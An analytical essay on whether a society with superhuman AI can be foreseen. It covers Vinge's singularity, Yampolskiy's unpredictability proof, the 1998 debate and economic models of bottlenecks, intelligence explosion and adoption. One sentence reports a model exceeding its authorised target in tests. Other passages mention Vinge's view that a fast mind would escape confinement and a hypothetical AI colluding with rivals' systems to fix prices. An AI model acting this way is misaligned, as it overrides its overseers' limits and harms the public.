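3. Greater minds will drive progress much faster, partly by creating minds greater still (the loop that others call an intelligence explosion).
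4. They will differ from us as much as we differ from animals, so we won't be able to follow how they do it.
5. Our models of the future come from a world that human minds shaped, so the models will fail.

Vinge called the point where prediction fails the Singularity, and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He later explained that he only used the word as mathematicians and physicists do, for a place where a smooth, simple model stops working. The name has misled people into thinking that something becomes infinite.

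Vinge used the comparison with animals to make one point about speed and another about depth. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can try things out in the real world. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still. On depth, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and clearly thought it wouldn't.

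He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. The fourth step requires strong superhumanity. A very fast engineer might produce a century of inventions in a month, and nobody would keep up with her, but other engineers could work through her notes afterwards. If a mind were as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, we couldn't understand its notes however long we studied them.

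His evidence that such minds are possible is thin. It consists of the analogy and the experience of science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and felt "an opaque wall across the future". But a novelist has to work out characters, motives and a plot, and will be unable to do so long before an economist becomes unable to predict whether wages will rise.

Vinge himself expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought that in the best case people might live as long as the universe does. These predictions are vague, but they show that he thought people could know something about the future such minds would bring.

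Five years later, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced the idea to two more cautious claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This wording allows for partial understanding, which the image of an opaque wall does not.

### Three schools of thought

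By then other writers were using "singularity" for other ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
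| Event horizon (Vinge) | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter ones | The loop runs away quickly and produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For instance, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, or who says the loop will run away quickly, is predicting events in a period that is unpredictable under the strong event horizon thesis.

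He stated the argument for the strong event horizon thesis more clearly than Vinge had, though he didn't endorse it. The argument is that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. Likewise, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so nobody can predict anything about the future after such a mind exists. The premise about chess is roughly right, but the conclusion is wrong, because a spectator who can't guess the moves may still know who is going to win.

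### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Contributors to Arbital, a reference website on mathematics and AI safety, used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for our state of mind when we think about a sufficiently intelligent program. In a passage quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), they wrote that we become less confident about the program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

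Suppose a club player with a chess rating of 2,000 meets a grandmaster with a rating of 2,750. Ratings are numbers calculated from past results, and the standard formula converts a lead of $D$ points into an expected score per game, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-750/400}} \approx 0.987$$

A grandmaster who plays 100 games against a club player should score nearly 99 points, but his moves are much harder to predict than his score. Suppose the club player gives each of his moves a 50% chance just before he plays it. That would be excellent guessing, since a typical position has thirty or more legal moves. Even so, she would give all forty of his moves in a game a combined probability of $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. If she could predict every move with certainty, she could play those moves herself and be as good as he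 is.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observer's beliefs change when she learns what happened. If she had given the event a probability $p$ and is now certain of it, her surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The club player's surprise is 40 bits for the grandmaster's forty moves and about 0.02 bits for the grandmaster's victory, if we ignore draws and treat 0.987 as the grandmaster's chance of winning.

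Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. That may be roughly right for the moves in a game, but the result becomes less surprising as the gap grows. It carries one bit of information when the players are equal, and this shrinks towards zero as one becomes much stronger.

So confidence about the result requires a large gap in ability. That makes Deep Blue a poor example, though nearly everyone uses it. Yampolskiy says its developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". But Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the 1997 match by only 3½ points to 2½, about what the formula predicts for a rating lead of 58 points, so nobody could have been nearly certain that it would win. If two very capable systems have opposite aims, a weaker observer may be unsure of both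 the moves and the result.

The system also has to be free of serious blind spots, which KataGo wasn't. Amateurs could beat the program that beat KataGo, so giving each of the three a single rating can't explain the results among them. Anyone who relied on KataGo's rating would have confidently and wrongly predicted that it would beat that program.

Finally, the observer has to know what the system is trying to do. In chess, the rules define the goal. Elsewhere she may have to infer it, though she can sometimes work out part of it. In Arbital's example, someone who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine of unknown purpose could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently, because a great many purposes need power.

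### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
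3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a person would get at least one of the smarter system's decisions wrong, not how many. Some answers are easy to predict. If someone asks a superintelligence for the sum of two and two, it will presumably answer four. Prediction also doesn't always require equal intelligence. A dog can predict a walk when it sees its owner pick up the lead.

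The second step also assumes that she has no help. A spectator at a computer chess tournament can often predict an engine's moves by running the same engine on her phone. Playing those moves herself wouldn't make her a better player, because the phone chose them. Similarly, an engineer with an exact copy of a system, the same inputs and a faster computer could predict its decisions. This would be much harder for a system at work in the world, because she would have to copy all the inputs it was going to receive, including other people's reactions to it. Running the copy might also be as risky as running the original.

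Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, that people may learn to predict overall outcomes with some certainty, and that we can make some predictions about the AI systems we design. His claim is that people can't predict the exact steps a smarter system would take.

He also cites two older results about programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular non-trivial way, such as producing a certain output. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Neither result has much to do with intelligence, because both apply to programs much simpler than a chess engine. Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program.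 Engineers can choose which programs to write, and sometimes they can prove the important properties of the ones they choose.

Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability doesn't support his conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, but everyone knows that it will be a chess move and won't hurt anyone. Whether people could similarly confine a much more capable system is a question about control. Vinge thought they couldn't, because a fast enough mind would find a way out, not because its decisions would be hard to guess.

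According to an Arbital passage that Yampolskiy quotes, a system may surprise people without being smarter than they are, because it searches among options that human minds handle badly. The program that beat KataGo is an example. So, contrary to the common view of narrow AI, unpredictable decisions don't distinguish general systems from narrow ones.

### From a system's decisions to its effects on society

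Suppose that nobody can foresee what a system will decide. Its effects may still be foreseeable if they don't vary much with its decisions. The chance of an effect $E$ is

$$P(E) = \sum_a P(a) \, P(E \mid a)$$

where $a$ stands for each course of action the system might choose. If $P(E \mid a)$ is about the same for every likely course of action, a forecaster loses nothing by not knowing which one it will be.

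Imagine that a company tells a very capable system to raise its profits. A forecaster can think of three plans that the system might adopt and considers them equally likely. Her estimates (the numbers are invented) are as follows:

| Plan | Chance that profits rise | Chance that customers are better off |
|---|---|---|
| Make a better product | 90% | 95% |
| Lobby for rules that shut out rivals | 90% | 30% |
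| Fix prices secretly with rivals' systems | 90% | 5% |
| Average | 90% | 43% |

She can be fairly sure about profits but has almost no idea about customers, because she can be much more confident about what a capable system is aiming at than about what else it will change along the way. Those other changes include most of what people mean by the effects of AI on society. Yampolskiy similarly says that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

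People can sometimes predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting every detail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids are irreducible in Wolfram's sense, so nobody can say what each cell will do without running the whole grid. Israeli and Goldenfeld still found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour. Similarly, traffic planners can predict a rush hour without knowing where any particular driver is going.

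Predicting the overall effect of many decisions works when each decision is small and they don't all push in the same direction. It fails when a single decision matters a great deal, such as whether to release a dangerous virus. It would also work badly if a million copies of one system all made the same mistake at once. A forecaster therefore has to know something about how many systems there will be, how alike they are and how much power each has. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't cover these factors, because it is about one person trying to predict what one system will do.

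### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Thirty-six years before Vinge's essay, the philosopher Karl Popper argued, without referring to superhuman minds, that nobody can predict the course of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.

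His second premise is almost a matter of logic, because anyone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction, the forecaster has to say what a wheel is, and in doing so he invents it.

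Yampolskiy's proof has much the same structure as Popper's argument. Anyone who could completely predict a decision would be able to make it, just as anyone who could completely predict a discovery would already have made it. But Popper's argument applies however intelligent the predictor is. He applied it to scientists, calculating machines and whole societies of them. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

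So Popper's argument applies as much to the steam engine, the contraceptive pill and every other invention as it does to AI. Yampolskiy quotes another passage from Arbital, according to which people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. Arbital gives this as a reason to expect surprises from smarter minds, but it is at least as good a reason to think that new knowledge causes the surprise, no matter who discovers it.

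Popper thought his argument still allowed some social prediction, such as economists' forecasts of what would happen under stated conditions, provided that new knowledge didn't change those conditions. People can also predict the effects of a discovery they can't yet make. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, but a health minister can work out that a cure would empty a lot of nursing-home beds. In the same way, people can reason about the effects of cheap machine labour without knowing how the machines will work.

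Vinge's defenders therefore need to say how superhuman AI differs from earlier inventions. *Re: The Singularity*, a message in a 1998 mailing-list debate, granted that people in 1798 couldn't have predicted 1898, and that people in 1898 couldn't have predicted 1998. It took Vinge's worry to be something worse, which is being unable even to imagine the possibilities. It added that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the freezing of bodies so that later doctors might revive them. Franklin did imagine something far ahead of his time, but his example can't show that people then had thought of every important possibility, since nobody can list the possibilities that no one has thought of.

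In a second message, *Singularity* (1998), Vinge argued that the human mind was flexible enough to absorb past changes, but that the change brought by superhuman AI would very likely be as large as the step from chimpanzee to human. If so, superhuman AI would be a special case, because people might not understand an invention even after someone had explained it to them. But this depends entirely on strong superhumanity. If the machines are only faster than people, their inventions will be like earlier ones, except that people will have less time to get used to them.

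### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity because he thought conversations about it rarely stayed on one subject long enough to test it. Thirteen did. As Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. The participants mostly accepted that machines might match people, which Vinge was used to hearing denied. Their most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

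The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to the word "unknowable", which he took to mean unpredictable. He argued that a prediction needn't be certain and only requires grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, he called it "ridiculous" to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. For example, even a very clever machine is unlikely to send a signal faster than light.

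Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Predictions based on physical limits are the safest anyone can make about a superintelligence, but people can't learn much about society from them alone, such as whether there will be jobs. Nielsen wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about.

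The philosopher Nick Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if there were several competing systems, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He expected people to build the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and thought these systems would have the power to shape the world to fit their builders' values. Anyone who knew those values could therefore, in his view, work out roughly what the world would look like.

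The economic argument is probably the best of these. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down no matter what kind of mind runs it, because firms that don't will fail. But this argument applies only if there are several competitors, and Bostrom suspected there might be only one superintelligence.

Bostrom acknowledged that his argument about values works only if the builders succeed in giving the system the values they intend. They can't yet take this for granted, since GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, often exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's tests, though GPT-6 Astra didn't. Even knowing the system's values may not be enough to predict the outcome. He also admitted that it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value, or what living in that world would be like.

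Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that we might understand superhumans no better than a goldfish understands us. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can therefore grasp the general nature of many kinds of mind. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, an earlier message to the same list, Hanson (1998) said that the sciences of the mind have developed many useful concepts for understanding minds, and that it would suggest a terrible failing in those sciences if superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

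Hanson's reply is strong, but it concerns understanding more than prediction. A programmer may know exactly how a chess engine searches and scores positions and still be unable to guess its next move. Mathematicians can often follow a proof that none of them could have predicted or found. Hanson gives a good reason to think that people could understand a smarter system's work to some extent, especially if it tried to explain, but he doesn't show that they could predict it.

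Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had an intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture more plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a human one, but it draws on vast unconscious machinery that gives it extraordinarily good intuition. He defended only the "mild form" of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and less knowable than before. He also said that if the transition were slow, speculating about what superhumans would be like would be a matter of life and death, which implies that speculation could tell us something.

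Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found the milder wording hard to object to and thought the real disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be unrecognisable in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read Vinge as assuming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He replied that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much.

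A rapid change would also be harder to predict than a slow one, because forecasters would have to get most of it right beforehand. If the change took a century, they could correct their models every few years and would never have to predict very far ahead.

Vinge answered that his two points left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified", and that he liked to speculate about it although he had no business doing so. He called it foolish to bet, but he ranked the possibilities. He put a very fast takeoff first and no Singularity at all second, which could happen if people never learned to manage such complex software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans.

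### Which form of the claim survives?

The laws of physics alone refute the strong event horizon thesis, and Vinge himself didn't hold it consistently. Bostrom also pointed out that it would undercut any case for precautions.

An unaided person can't consistently predict the particular decisions of a system that is much better than she is at a task, so she can't predict the effects that depend on which decisions it makes. This is already true of chess programs, but it hardly matters there because a chess program can only move pieces on a board. Far more would depend on the decisions of a system that could run a company, design drugs and write laws. Breadth makes AI harder to anticipate for this reason, not because a general system's decisions are any harder to guess than a chess program's.

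Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, remains a conjecture. The best evidence for it would be discoveries that people can use and check but can't understand, even with patient help from whatever made them. Vinge thought one early sign that the Singularity was likely on its way would be programmers no longer specifying how their most powerful systems should behave and relying instead on methods closer to biology. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, since a training program sets their weights and no engineer can fully explain a particular answer. But a system with obscure workings can still produce results that people can understand. For example, biologists can understand the protein shapes AlphaFold predicts, even though its network is hard to interpret.

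Anyone who says that an effect of general AI can't be anticipated should therefore explain how that effect depends on the systems' particular choices. For example, how much electricity data centres will use depends very little on what the systems write, while whether voters will still believe what they read depends on it a great deal.

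## How much can be foreseen about a society with general AI?

Economists who forecast the effects of AI usually ask how much of an economy's work machines will do, how soon, and what will hold back the rest. They rarely try to guess what a particular system will decide, so they mostly avoid Vinge's problem of predicting a smarter mind. Their forecasts still range from about 1% of extra output in a decade to growth of tens of percent a year.

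### The bottleneck formula

Much of this range comes from disagreement about what happens when machines do some tasks very well and others not at all. For example, software might draw up the plans for a house in a second, but bricklayers would still need time to build it.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are complements when it is below 1, so a shortage of one task holds back the whole. The arithmetic is simplest when $\sigma$ is one half. Let $s$ be the share of tasks, weighted by what the economy spends on them, whose output stays at today's level. If AI multiplies the output of all the other tasks by $m$, total output grows by a factor of

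$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/m}$$

Suppose half the tasks stay as they are. If AI multiplies the output of the other half by 10, total output rises 1.8-fold. If it multiplies that half by 100, the total rises 1.98-fold, and no further improvement to that half can raise it more than 2-fold. If only a tenth of the tasks stay as they are, the limit is 10-fold. In general the limit is $1/s$, where $s$ is the share of tasks that stay as they are. If AI improves every task by a factor of $m$, $s$ is zero and total output also grows by a factor of $m$, with no fixed limit.

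The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general version, in which the limit is $(1/s)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The table shows how many times today's output an economy could reach if some of its work became unlimited:

| Work that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
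| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly all cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All of it | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which implies that perfect machines for every desk job would make an economy only about a fifth richer. A value of 0.75 implies that the same machines would make it more than three times as rich.

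These limits also assume that workers replaced by machines don't move to the remaining tasks. If they all could, and every task had begun with the same number of workers per unit of spending, the limit at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be $1/s^2$. It would be 4 instead of 2 with half the tasks left, and 100 instead of 10 with a tenth left. So the size of the gain depends partly on whether people can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse or electrician, and not only on the machines' abilities.

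This formula can express most of the disagreement among forecasters. If AI makes 1% of today's work unlimited within ten years, then at $\sigma = 0.5$ it can add about 1% to output over the decade. If it does the same for 90% of the work, output can rise tenfold, or about 26% a year.

### Growth forecasts and their assumptions

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, the figure that Marcus and his co-authors cited. He assumed that in this time firms would profitably use AI for only about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. His estimate is the product of these two figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over the decade. We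 can't learn much about AGI from either estimate, because both concern AI much like that of 2024.

Jones and Tonetti look further ahead, with a model in which automation feeds on itself. Richer economies spend more on research, research makes machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They run the model twice:

- In the slow version, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend.
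- In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

An infinite income only means that the model has stopped describing anything real, but it does show that the bottlenecks have gone.

The historical data behind these numbers is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

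Many economists find slow growth plausible because nothing since 1870 has changed the American trend for long. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electric light, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive. This is good evidence that one impressive technology needn't speed up growth. But none of those technologies could do nearly all the tasks that people can. The 2% trend also began with an acceleration, since income per person had hardly grown for centuries before the industrial revolution.

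The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. The post gives their fastest scenario as 13% by then, but the figure in their March 2026 draft is nearly 10%, which they say may change. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which machines take over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

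In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Evidence from the next few years may not settle that disagreement. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version of their model under three assumptions about the distant future. In one, 3% of tasks always need a person, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. In another, machines learn to do every task, and growth explodes. The two paths look the same for 75 years, so even a government with perfect statistics could spend that time without knowing which one it was on.

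### The intelligence explosion

Forecasts of the fastest change depend on machines that do research, especially on AI. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, set out the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

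The conclusion needs one more premise. A machine may be able to design a better one and still find each improvement harder than the last. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the percentage by which the yearly improvement in $A$ rises when $A$ itself rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and chips held constant. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

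- If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.5, the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months, and progress gradually fizzles out.
- If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.5, the next two take about 8½ and 6 months. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months.

Good assumed that $\mathcal{E}$ would be above 1. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that nobody has given strong enough evidence for such growth, which would have to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence rises that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

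Thorstad uses an example from demography to warn against extrapolating accelerating growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept doubling chip capacity about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

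The chip figures don't rule out an explosion once machines can replace researchers. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. Ideas were getting harder to find, but progress would still have sped up enormously if every doubling of capacity had also doubled the research effort. It didn't, because chips couldn't do the researchers' jobs. Thorstad is still right that past growth gives no grounds for expecting an explosion.

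In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a similar figure for chips and separate three loops that Good treated as one. In the first, AI improves AI software, and each round takes about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model. In the second, AI designs better chips, which takes many months to have an effect. In the third, robots build more chip factories, which takes years. They estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating once it was fully automatic, 75% with better chip designs as well, and 90% with all three. These odds leave out regulation and war. They are also rough, since the first rests on an estimate that doubling the research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4, where progress would peter out, to 3.6, where it would accelerate dramatically.

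### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate in September of whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any more human researchers or chips. It could if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at a tripling each year, so $r$ is 1.
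- $c$ is how much AI capability rises with software efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put $c$ at about 6.5. A tripling of efficiency then adds about 7 points.
- $e$ is how much research effort rises, as a proportion, when capability goes up by one point.

With these values, $e$ has to be above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual value, they took a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, which gives

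$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

So the loop seems to fall well short of sustaining itself, particularly since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would make $e$ only 0.02 to 0.04 over the same 16 points.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold each year. If research effort is still only tripling, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.07, below 0.09. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again, but only the companies know by how much. Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine economists involved, call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and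 say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The value of $e$ also seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. Suppose training a model takes two steps, and AI can reduce the resources needed for only one of them. Once that step needs almost none, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and progress stalls for the same reason that total output stops at $1/s$. Experiments are another likely bottleneck, because researchers can't test new ideas until chips are available. Experiments took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

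An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving software, mathematics and other work that a program can check, while improving only slowly at running a school or a sales team. Scores on AI research benchmarks would then rise sharply, but economic growth would hardly change. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though they add that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that quickly makes it broad.

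### The speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even very capable AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call normal although both transformed the world. They divide this change into four stages: researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations rebuild their work around them. An AI company can speed up the first stage on its own, but the later ones depend on habits, contracts, training and law.

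Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but most factory owners at first only replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. One widely used program for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of the cases when researchers checked it at a hospital. Its developers couldn't have learned this from a benchmark, because its value depended on how it worked with real patients and busy doctors. If developers can only find such problems by testing a system on a small scale and then a larger one, better models won't shorten the process much.

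In terms of the bottleneck formula, AI may raise $m$ very fast, but $s$ falls only as quickly as organisations can change. The effects on society then arrive over decades, so people can watch them and correct what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor base their proposals for oversight on this.

The evidence from ordinary firms supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may miss small savings, and a firm's accounts don't show what consumers gain from a free chatbot, but executives would be unlikely to miss a revolution in productivity.

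AI companies are adopting their own products much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code isn't the same as more progress, but these firms have clearly changed how they work in far less than the forty years factories took. Some of the best-known critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think the most important changes will happen inside AI companies. If AI research speeds up inside a few of them, hospitals and banks could be adopting this year's models when the laboratories are already several generations ahead.

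Critics can also argue that AGI might be easier to adopt than electricity was. A system that could do most office work could help to reorganise the office, whereas a dynamo couldn't help to plan a factory's new layout. The system might also join a firm much as a new employee does, without any reorganisation. Today's systems are still bad at learning the unwritten procedures that a new employee picks up, so this objection applies to systems nobody has built yet. New firms could also start without the old habits, as online shops did, and drive slower firms out of business.

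Slow adoption gives little protection against harms that one user can cause. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else would add little to growth, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. The average firm's rate of adoption doesn't help predict how soon such an attack might happen.

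Having time to correct a mistake also doesn't mean that people will correct it. Doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, but American drivers could still buy it in the 1990s. The lead spread slowly and everyone could watch it happen, but the companies that sold it had more influence than the doctors.

Resistance can also slow AI in ways that a theory of adoption might miss. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. If progress still depends on ever more computing power, county planning boards could affect how soon AGI arrives.

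### What people foresaw of the industrial revolution

The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for transformative AI, and some of the best economists in history lived through its early decades. They foresaw a fair amount but often drew the wrong conclusions from it.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population tends to double about every 25 years, while food supplies can grow by at most a fixed amount in the same period. After two centuries there would be 256 times as many people but only 9 times as much food. He concluded that hunger, disease or late marriage must keep the numbers down, and that wages could never stay much above subsistence. Malthus had good data and a sensible model that fairly described most earlier centuries, but it was ceasing to apply just as he published it. Between 1801 and 1901 the population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million to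 32 million, and by the end of the century ordinary workers were much better off.

The Marquis de Condorcet made better predictions than Malthus. In a book published in 1795, he said that science would get far more food from the same land, and that people would one day choose to have fewer children. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him. A careful reader in 1798 would probably have sided with Malthus, because all the evidence supported Malthus's view, and a correct prediction doesn't help much if nobody can tell beforehand that it is correct.

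David Ricardo thought that a growing population would push farmers onto poorer land. Grain would become more expensive, landlords would take a growing share of the national income as rent, and profits would fall until investors stopped investing. He added that Britain could delay this by importing grain freely. Parliament repealed the main taxes on imported grain in 1846, railways and steamships later brought in cheap wheat from North America, and rents fell. Ricardo's forecast did not come true, but he was right about the effect of changing the law. He could hardly have foreseen the part railways would play, since he died two years before the first public steam railway opened.

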